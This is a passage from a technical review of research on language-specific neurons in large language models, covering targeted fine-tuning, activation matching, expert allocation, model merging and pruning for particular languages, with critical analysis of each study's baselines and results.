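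The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 English XNLI examples and tested it in three other languages. The table gives accuracy in percent for neurons selected by LAPE.

| Feed-forward neurons trained | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| English neurons | 80.2 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Neurons of the test language | 80.1 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Both | 80.1 | 74.9 | 70.0 |
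| Random neurons | 80.1 | 74.8 | 69.8 |

The choice of neurons made no difference. Every run also trained the attention layers and the classification head, which Mondal and colleagues conclude were enough to learn the task. The random control used 10 neurons per layer, apparently without matching the number of language neurons, but the results were so close that a better match would hardly matter.

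The training data contained no Hindi, so the experiment tests whether Hindi neurons help transfer a task from English, not whether a model can learn Hindi through them. Hindi neurons are mostly inactive on English text, so English examples provide little signal for adjusting them.

#### Training on text in the target language

Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2025) used a different design in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* and got a much more positive result.

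| | Mondal and colleagues | Gurgurov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | English task examples | Up to 100 million tokens of web text in the target language |
| Objective | Choose the right label | Predict the next token |
| Weights trained | Masked LoRA on neurons, plus attention layers and classification head | All weights of the selected neurons, nothing else |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
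| Random control | 10 neurons per layer | As many neurons as in the language's own set |

They applied LAPE to 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh, Georgian and Nepali, and kept the neurons with the lowest 5% of scores instead of the usual 1%. They trained the gate, up-projection and output weights of each selected neuron, which in Llama 3.1 8B is 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights per neuron. Georgian has 1,150 selected neurons and thus 14.1 million trainable weights, or 0.18% of the model. Welsh has the most, with 6,020 neurons, or 0.92% of the model.

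The next table shows average scores for Llama 3.1 8B over the 12 languages. The target-language tests are Belebele, SIB-200, in which the model picks the topic of a text, and translation to and from English. The general tests are six sets of multiple-choice questions in English. The IA³ method trains only scaling factors for existing activations.

| What was trained | Share of weights | Target-language tests | General tests |
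|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 29.6 | 63.1 |
| All weights | 100% | 11.9 | 25.5 |
| All feed-forward weights | 70% | 21.8 | 38.6 |
| LoRA | 0.7% | 28.4 | 56.1 |
| IA³ | 0.006% | 30.1 | 63.2 |
| Random neurons | 0.2–1% | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Language neurons | 0.2–1% | 33.0 | 63.0 |

Training only the language neurons gives the best target-language score and loses almost nothing in English. Models with all their weights trained fell to 35% on PIQA, below the 50% expected from guessing between its two options. Forgetting facts alone would not push accuracy below chance, so these models had probably stopped giving answers in the required form after long training on plain web text.

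The same problem affects the comparison with random neurons. In translation, training random neurons worked nearly as well as training language neurons, raising the average BLEU score from 18.3 to 22.1, compared with 22.4 for language neurons. Most of the difference in the overall score comes from Belebele and SIB-200, where the model chooses an option. On Belebele, training random neurons lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 59.8%, while training language neurons raised it slightly to 66.8%. The main benefit of choosing language neurons seems to be that training does less damage.

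Results for two other models point the same way. Averages of the published scores for each language give:

| Model | Target-language tests: before / random / language neurons | General tests: before / random / language neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6 / 29.9 / 33.0 | 63.1 / 58.8 / 63.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 26.2 / 29.0 / 29.7 | 67.8 / 59.6 / 64.5 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 25.7 / 35.4 / 36.3 | 74.1 / 70.3 / 72.7 |

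In Mistral and Aya, training language neurons gave target-language scores less than a point higher than training random neurons, and in Mistral the random neurons gave better results in 7 of the 12 languages. Scores on the general tests fell less with language neurons in all three models. The paper's claim that general abilities are fully preserved holds only for Llama, since Mistral's score fell by 3.3 points and Aya's by 1.4.

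A neuron that is quiet in most of the other 11 languages is probably also quiet in English, which was not in the set, so changing it would do little harm to the model's English. Position may also matter, because Gurgurov and colleagues spread their random neurons evenly over the layers, whereas most language neurons are in the later ones. Changing random neurons in the later layers might do equally little damage.

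The comparison with LoRA is also less convincing than it looks in the table. LoRA was trained at the same learning rate as the neurons and tested only on Llama. *One Model to Translate Them All?* compared eight LoRA settings before choosing one, and its LoRA models translated from English into four Indian languages about as well as fully fine-tuned ones (18.0 BLEU against 18.2). A better-tuned LoRA might therefore close much of the gap.

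Gains varied widely by language. Llama's average rose by 8.8 points in Maltese but fell by 1.1 in Georgian, which has the smallest set of neurons. Increasing the text from 50 to 200 million tokens helped in five of the seven languages where this was tested. In the later layers, the output weights changed three to five times as much as the gate and up-projection weights, so training mostly changed what the neurons output and had little effect on when they fire. Training all three kinds of weights still worked best on average.

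### Training activations to match English

One can also train the model to make its activations in a weak language resemble those in English, instead of restricting which weights change. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much activations differed between languages in Gemma 2 2B, then tried this method on the model.

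They used autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer. For each feature, they collected English phrases that activated it to more than 80% of its highest recorded strength. They translated the phrases by machine into nine languages and averaged the feature's strength on the translations. They then compared Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian with five languages that have less training text, namely Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam:

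gap = (average for the first group − average for the second group) / average for the first group

The gap is largest at layer 6, at 26.27%, and is still 19.89% at layer 25.

Translations could score lower just because the English phrases were chosen for activating the feature most strongly. Suppose a feature for harbours averages 6 on ordinary English phrases about harbours. The phrases that activate it most strongly might average 9, partly because of their exact wording. A translation keeps the topic but changes the wording, so it would score closer to 6 even if the model treated both languages identically.

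This affects translations into Spanish as well as Malayalam, so it creates a gap between the groups only if it affects Malayalam's group more. That is likely, since machine translation is usually worse for languages with less text, and Spanish and Italian share many words with English. Choosing Hindi phrases that strongly activate a feature and translating them into English would show how much of the gap is due to selection.

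The gap is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that many neuron clusters are active more often in Bengali than in English. They counted how often a cluster ranks among the model's most active on ordinary text in each language. Sin and colleagues measured how strongly a feature responds to translations of phrases selected for their effect in English. A cluster can be active often in Bengali text even if features respond weakly to these translations.

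#### The loss function and its results

To close the gap, Sin and colleagues trained the model with LoRA on this loss:

loss = |u − v| + α · ‖u − u_orig‖²

Here u is the activation for an English phrase, v is the activation for its translation, and u_orig is the English activation before training. The first term penalizes the difference between the two languages' activations, and the second penalizes changes to the English activation. If u and u_orig are 8, v is 5 and α is 1, the loss is 3. Lowering the English activation to 5 would reduce the first term to zero but raise the second to 9. Raising the translation's activation to 8 instead brings the loss to zero.

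At layer 20, activations rose by 93.87% in Marathi, 87.69% in Malayalam, 86.32% in Hindi and around 70% even in Russian and Chinese, while English kept about 91% of its original strength. A rise of 36% would be enough to close the largest gap between the two groups, so all the translations evidently started far below English, as expected if the phrases favoured English.

Although the model's Malayalam activations nearly doubled, its accuracy barely changed. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its Malayalam score rose by 1.44 points, from 26.34% to about 27.8%. The paper also gives this gain as 5.47%, which is relative to the starting score. The new score is still close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing, while the model scores 53.67% in English.

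This is unsurprising, because the loss does not reward predicting text or answering questions. Weak activations may result from the model's poor Malayalam rather than cause it. Sin and colleagues conclude that matching activations is not enough. Their experiment also lacks the most informative baseline, ordinary LoRA training on the same translated phrases.

### Adding experts where the language neurons are

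A third approach freezes the original weights and adds new ones. Researchers can turn an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model by adding experts to each layer and training them on the new language. They then train the router on a small mixture of data from the old and new languages so that the model keeps its earlier abilities.

Li and Yanaka (2026), in *NeuronMoE*, use language neurons to decide how many experts each layer gets. They rank neurons in Llama 3.2 3B by average precision, the method of Kojima and colleagues, and take up to 1,000 for English and 1,000 for the new language. Let S be the number of distinct neurons from both lists in a layer. With at least one expert and at most six per layer, the allocation for Greek is:

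experts = 1 + 5 · (S − 6) / (342 − 6), rounded down

The numbers 6 and 342 are the lowest and highest values of S in the model. Layer 0 has 342 neurons and gets six experts. Layer 21 has 232 neurons, which gives 4.36, so it gets four experts. Layer 10 has seven neurons and gets one expert.

This gives 49 experts for Greek. An earlier method, LayerMoE, uses 84 because it puts at least two in every layer. It assigns them by how similar the languages' representations are in each layer's attention part. Li and Yanaka describe the two methods' performance as comparable. The table shows the average gain over the original model, in points, on four tests in the new language. The Greek results were measured after router training, and the others before it.

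| Language | Experts: LayerMoE | Experts: NeuronMoE | Gain: LayerMoE | Gain: NeuronMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 84 | 49 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Turkish | 84 | 50 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Hungarian | 84 | 47 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

NeuronMoE uses 56% to 60% of the experts and achieves 52% to 68% of the gain. One might expect roughly that result from using fewer experts, regardless of where they were placed. In Greek, Belebele accuracy fell slightly below the original model's. After the Greek training, NeuronMoE's English scores averaged about half a point higher than LayerMoE's, but after the Turkish and Hungarian training the two methods differed by about 0.2 points or less.

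Li and Yanaka also conclude that the allocation of experts across layers matters more than the number of experts, but none of their experiments compares different allocations of the same number. The obvious baseline would be 49 experts spread evenly over the 28 layers. All the results are from single runs, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

Another weakness of the formula is that it gives layer 0 the most new capacity for Greek because of that layer's English neurons, which number 322, compared with only 21 Greek ones. A variant based only on Greek neurons would put the most experts in layer 21. A variant based only on English neurons scored 33.1% on the Greek version of ARC-Challenge, compared with 34.2% for the full method at the same stage. However, it had 37 experts, 12 fewer than the full method, so the difference doesn't show that counting Greek neurons helps.

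After training, the new experts differed widely in how many of their neurons strongly separated Greek from other languages. In the last layer, one expert had 405 such neurons and two of the others had none. Some of the added capacity may therefore do little for Greek in particular.

### How alignment training changes language neurons

The methods so far use language neurons to decide what to train. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model without selecting any neurons, then looked at how its neurons had changed. Their method, multilingual alignment, teaches a model to reason in other languages as it does in English:

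1. The model answers a maths problem in English, and answers the same problem several times in another language.
2. A separate translation model scores each of the other answers by how probable it is as a translation of the English one.
3. Training raises the probability of high-scoring answers relative to low-scoring ones.

Training MistralMathOctopus only on Chinese and German, with ordinary LoRA and 10,000 pairs of answers per language, raised MGSM accuracy by an average of 5.0 points in those two languages and 6.9 points in the seven other non-English languages. Accuracy rose by 12.4 points in French and 8.8 in Swahili. Training on Swahili and Thai instead gave similar results.

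After training, the number of neurons tied to a single language fell slightly, while the number shared by several languages rose. This shift occurred mainly in the late layers. In the middle layers, neurons active in all ten languages became more common. The selected neurons overlapped before and after training by 95.6% for the single-language group and 92.1% for the shared group.

These results suggest that some kinds of training should not be limited to language neurons. If a model can already solve a problem in English, training may help most by improving its use of shared neurons, which stay frozen when only Swahili neurons are trained. Gurgurov and colleagues instead aimed to teach the model more of the language itself. The two studies use different models and tests, so comparing them doesn't show which approach is better.

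### Merging models trained for different languages

Someone who trains a separate model for each language may later want to combine them. Model merging does this without further training. It subtracts the original weights θ₀ from each fine-tuned model's weights and adds the differences Δ back to the original:

θ_merged = θ₀ + α₁Δ₁ + α₂Δ₂ + …

*One Model to Translate Them All?* tested this with Qwen2.5 3B. It fine-tuned all the weights separately for translation between English and each of Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, using 5 to 10 million sentence pairs per language. It then merged the models with four methods, some of which first remove small or conflicting weight changes. The table gives BLEU scores averaged over the four languages.

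| Model | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| Four separate models | 32.6 | 18.2 |
| Best merged model | 22.1 | 3.6 |
| One model trained on all four languages | 17.9 | 11.2 |

Merging works moderately well when every model outputs English, but it removes nearly everything the models learned when each outputs a different language. The loss was smaller for German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which the original model already translated into fairly well, though merging still removed most of the improvement.

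The models use largely the same neurons, though they might conflict less if they used different ones. The study measured the cosine similarity between the neuron firing rates of two fine-tuned models and found values above 0.98 in most middle and upper layers. Firing rates are never negative, which raises the similarity. For example, two neurons with rates of 0.2 and 0.4 in one model and 0.4 and 0.2 in the other still have a similarity of 0.8. The overlap is still high enough to rule out separate sets of neurons for each language.

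When two models translate out of English, the vectors they compute at the last layer while writing their target languages have little in common. Their average similarity is 0.10 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. For translation into English, it is 0.78 to 0.89. Recorded activations can therefore show that two models use the same neurons without showing that their weights are compatible.

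LoRA does not avoid the problem, since merging separately trained LoRA updates gave BLEU scores of almost zero. Keeping one update per language and loading the right one for each request preserves the full quality but makes the system more complicated. Training only language neurons might make merging easier, because the updates for unrelated languages would mostly change different weights. One could test this by adding the Maltese and Nepali updates from the subnetwork study to the same Llama model and measuring its performance in both languages again.

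### Which comparisons to run first

Before training selected neurons, a practitioner should train ordinary LoRA on the same text, with about the same number of trainable weights. Each method needs its own learning-rate search, since a rate that suits one may leave the other undertrained. If LoRA does as well as training selected neurons on both the target language and English, selecting neurons is unnecessary.

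The next step, as in an ablation study, is to compare training the language neurons with training several sets of random neurons, equal in number and taken from the same layers. The tests should include translation or free writing in the target language as well as multiple-choice questions, because a model can learn the language and still forget how to answer in the required form. They should also cover English and any other language the model has to keep. The evidence so far suggests that language neurons are most likely to have an advantage over random ones in preserving those languages.

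## Pruning a model for one language

Pruning removes weights from a trained model so that it needs less memory or computation. If someone uses a model only in French, the parts that French text hardly activates may be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues tested this by leaving out the neuron clusters that are rarely active for a language.

### Leaving out rarely active clusters

After recording how often each cluster is active in a language, they tried two ways of choosing which ones to keep:

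- **Frequency threshold.** Keep every cluster that is active on at least a certain share of tokens, such as 5%, whatever its layer.
- **Fixed share per layer.** Rank the clusters within each layer by frequency and keep the top 70%, 80% or 90%.

Suppose an early layer has four clusters that are active on 14%, 11%, 9% and 8% of French tokens, and a deep layer has four that are active on 30%, 7%, 2% and 1%. A 5% threshold removes two clusters, both from the deep layer. Keeping the top three in each layer also removes two, but it cuts the 8% cluster and keeps the 2% one.

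In Llama 2 7B, the two methods gave similar perplexity when they removed similar numbers of clusters, but the threshold method gave clearly better accuracy on X-CSQA. This is probably because activity in Llama's deep layers is concentrated in a few clusters, so a threshold can remove many clusters there and few from the earlier layers.

The table shows the threshold results, averaged over the languages in each test. The second figure in each pair comes from keeping the same number of clusters, chosen at random.

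| Model | Clusters kept | Perplexity: frequent / random | X-CSQA: frequent / random | MGSM: frequent / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | All | 5.25 | 42.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | About 92% | 7.20 / 11.90 | 42.3% / 40.7% | 11.7% / 8.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | About 75% | 15.56 / 139,192 | 32.3% / 22.5% | 3.5% / 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | All | 5.15 | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | About 92% | 6.25 / 7,631 | 65.5% / 17.8% | 63.0% / 6.6% |
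| Llama 3 70B | About 87% | 8.18 / 1,457 | 63.1% / 6.4% | 53.3% / 1.5% |

Removing about a quarter of the feed-forward weights saves about 18% of the computation, but it triples Llama 2's perplexity and eliminates almost half of its above-chance accuracy on X-CSQA. Removing about 8% does much less harm, but by the same ratio it saves only about 6% of the computation. The method saves memory only if the model serves a single language, because a server that handles several languages has to keep all the weights and can only skip some of the calculations.

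### Do pruned models beat the original?

Liu and colleagues report that some pruned models did better than the originals. Llama 3 70B, pruned to about 92% of its clusters, improved on X-CSQA in five of eight languages. The largest gain was in Portuguese, from 66.5% to 68.7%, while the Hindi score fell from 60.0% to 57.2%.

Most of these changes are small enough to be chance. Each score comes from 1,000 questions, so a score near 68% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The comparison is more precise than that because both versions answered the same questions. How much more precise depends on how many answers changed, which the paper does not report. If pruning changed 100 answers at random, the score would typically move up or down by about one point. Average accuracy over the eight languages stayed the same, and perplexity rose in every language, including Portuguese (from 5.23 to 6.02).

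Pruning sometimes raises a model's score by more than chance would explain. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and its accuracy on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, rose from 56.3% to 61.7%. But a higher score doesn't always mean a more capable model. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) removed a quarter of the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, and its accuracy at finding brand names in business descriptions rose from 64.8% to 68.7%. Every description in the test contained a brand, and the pruned model scored higher because it wrongly answered that there was none less often than the original did.

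Random clusters are also a weak baseline. For English in Llama 2 7B, three random draws at the lower of the two sizes gave an average perplexity of 3,330 with a standard deviation of 4,647. These figures are consistent with two of the pruned models having a perplexity of about 44 and the third about 9,900. The model apparently cannot work without a few particular clusters, and much of the advantage of selecting by frequency may come from always keeping them. In French, where no random draw went badly wrong, X-CSQA accuracy was 25.7% with random clusters and 26.5% with frequent ones.

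An established pruning method would be a better baseline. It would also help to test each language with the clusters selected for another. If Llama answered French questions as well with the clusters selected for Chinese as with those selected for French, the selection would have little to do with language.

### Activation counts and other pruning scores

How often a unit is active is only a partial guide to its importance. Liu and colleagues' method may remove clusters with large negative values, since it counts them as inactive. Neurons that rarely fire can also matter. *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models* (Kurz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the neurons in Llama 3 8B with the lowest LAPE scores fired least often on German text but tended to have large outputs.

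*Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead selects neurons by their effect on a layer's output. Its method, Cus-Prun, removes neurons from the attention and feed-forward blocks if doing so hardly changes that output on any text in a sample. Pruning 25% of Llama 3 8B for German lowered its XQuAD score from 52.9 to 48.3 and its XNLI score from 62.0 to 56.8. Its average on three English tests also fell, from 64.1 to 54.7.

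Cus-Prun seems to reduce maths accuracy less than pruning by frequency counts does. With a 25% cut, it lowered Llama 2 13B's accuracy on MGSM from 17.5% to 12.7%, while the frequency threshold lowered Llama 2 7B's from 13.2% to 3.5%. This is not a controlled comparison, since the models and languages differ and Cus-Prun also spared neurons that mattered for the type of task.

Wanda, a widely used pruning method, removes individual weights. It multiplies the size of each weight by the strength of its input over a sample of text, then sets the weights with the lowest scores to zero. A weight of 0.4 with an input strength of 5 scores 2, so Wanda would remove it before a weight of 0.1 with an input strength of 50, which scores 5.

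*M-Wanda* (Choenni and Titov, 2025) adapts this score to favour inputs that vary between languages and are often active. It also removes fewer weights from layers whose activations are more similar across languages. With half of Llama 3 8B's weights removed, average perplexity over 15 languages was 19.59 with Wanda and 18.57 with M-Wanda, compared with 11.38 for the full model. Pruning the layers unequally, without the new score, gave 18.61, so almost none of the gain came from the new score.

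This supports Liu and colleagues' advice to prune some layers more than others, but not their choice of layers. M-Wanda spares the early layers and the last few, whereas a frequency threshold probably prunes Llama's deep layers most.

### The language of the calibration text

A pruning method measures activations on calibration text, which is usually in English. Kurz and colleagues compared calibration text in seven languages, removing half the weights of Llama 3 and Aya 23 models with Wanda or SparseGPT, a related method that also adjusts the remaining weights.

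Calibrating in the target language nearly always gave the lowest perplexity. With SparseGPT, Llama 3 8B's perplexity on Arabic was 17.2 after Arabic calibration and 34.4 after English calibration. Results on tasks were less consistent, with the target language best in 26 of 50 comparisons, and Kurz and colleagues stress that calibrating in the target language does not guarantee the best accuracy. But if the calibration language made no difference, each of the seven languages would be best in only about seven of the 50 comparisons, so the target language is still a sensible default.

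Calibrating in the target language cannot prevent all the damage from pruning. When Llama 3 8B had to answer factual questions in German from memory, its F1 score fell from 26.8 to 6.0 after pruning with Wanda and to 10.5 with SparseGPT, even with German calibration.

The measured effect of pruning also depends on the type of test. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows that pruned models can still choose the right option in a multiple-choice test when they can no longer produce the answer. After Wanda removed half of Qwen3 8B's weights, accuracy on open questions fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

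### Removing experts from mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its experts in memory, so deleting some of them saves a lot of space. *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (2022) introduced language-specific expert pruning in a translation model. A common method for today's general models is REAP, which gives each expert the score

S = average of (router weight × size of the expert's output)

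over the calibration tokens that the router sends to it. Suppose expert A receives 1% of tokens, with a router weight of 0.3 and an output of size 10, and expert B receives 40%, with a weight of 0.1 and an output of size 5. REAP gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 0.5, so it would remove B first. A frequency count would remove A.

Evidence is mixed on which ranking is better. In one set of results in *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026), removing 10% of experts by frequency gave an average of 46.6 over eight tests, compared with 48.4 for REAP. For translation, *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (Martin, Bandarkar and Peng, 2026) ranks experts by their average router weight over all tokens, which depends partly on frequency. It also keeps more experts in layers where routing differs most between languages,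 mainly the first and last. With half the experts of GPT-OSS-20B removed, this method scored 0.864 on xCOMET, a learned measure of translation quality, compared with 0.801 for REAP. With heavier pruning of Qwen3-30B-A3B, REAP did better.

#### English calibration and Lithuanian

*English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) pruned four models with REAP, using English, Lithuanian or mixed calibration text. With English calibration text, removing a quarter of the experts lowered Belebele accuracy by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 93.3% in English but fell from 89.9% to 22.3% in Lithuanian, which is no better than guessing.

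Calibrating in Lithuanian prevented most of this loss, with little harm to English:

| Calibration text, 25% of experts removed | Rise in NLL, English | Rise in NLL, Lithuanian |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.2% | 55.2% |
| Lithuanian | 5.6% | 3.2% |

The result also appeared with Europarl, a collection of parliamentary debates with the same content in both languages, so differences in subject matter cannot explain it.

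The two kinds of calibration keep 90% to 94% of the same experts, so the damage comes from losing a small number of experts. In the last layers, the eight experts used most for Lithuanian receive 55% to 72% of its routing, while the top eight for English receive 19% to 39%. English calibration removes some of the experts needed for Lithuanian. English tokens are spread over more experts, so losing a few does less harm. This explanation is based on correlations, since Rasymas and Kvedaras did not restore the removed experts to see whether performance in Lithuanian recovered.

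Salim and colleagues had better results with English calibration. In gpt-oss-20b, it worked about as well as calibration in the test language for seven languages, including Arabic and Japanese, as long as most of the experts remained. With heavier pruning, it did worse. All seven languages have plenty of text on the web, while Lithuanian makes up only 0.17% of a recent web archive. The amount of training text could plausibly explain the disagreement, but this is unproven because the studies also used different models and pruning methods.

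#### What happens to languages left out

Liu and colleagues tested each pruned model only in the language they had pruned it for, so their results do not show what the other languages lose. The expert studies provide some evidence. English did well after Lithuanian calibration, but Lithuanian lost heavily after English calibration. Martin and colleagues calibrated on translation between English and German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, and found that Russian, Spanish and Mandarin held up about as well as those four. Those three languages all have plenty of training text, while Lithuanian has much less, which suggests that low-resource languages are at greater risk when they are missing from the calibration text.

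Pruning half of the experts is risky even when the calibration text is in the target language. After Lithuanian calibration, three of the four models lost 6 to 15 points on Lithuanian Belebele, and the fourth, Gemma 4, fell to chance. The best result came from removing a quarter of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after Lithuanian or mixed calibration, which kept its scores within one point of the original in both languages.

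### Comparing with a smaller model

Anyone considering pruning should also test a smaller, unpruned model. Choenni and Titov found that Llama 3 8B with half its weights removed did not outperform the unpruned 3B version on multilingual tasks. Martin and colleagues cut GPT-OSS-20B from 20.9 to 11.3 billion weights, and its xCOMET translation score fell only from 0.942 to 0.930. But TranslateGemma, a dedicated translation model with 4.3 billion weights, scored 0.945. Pruning is most useful when no small model handles the language and the task well.
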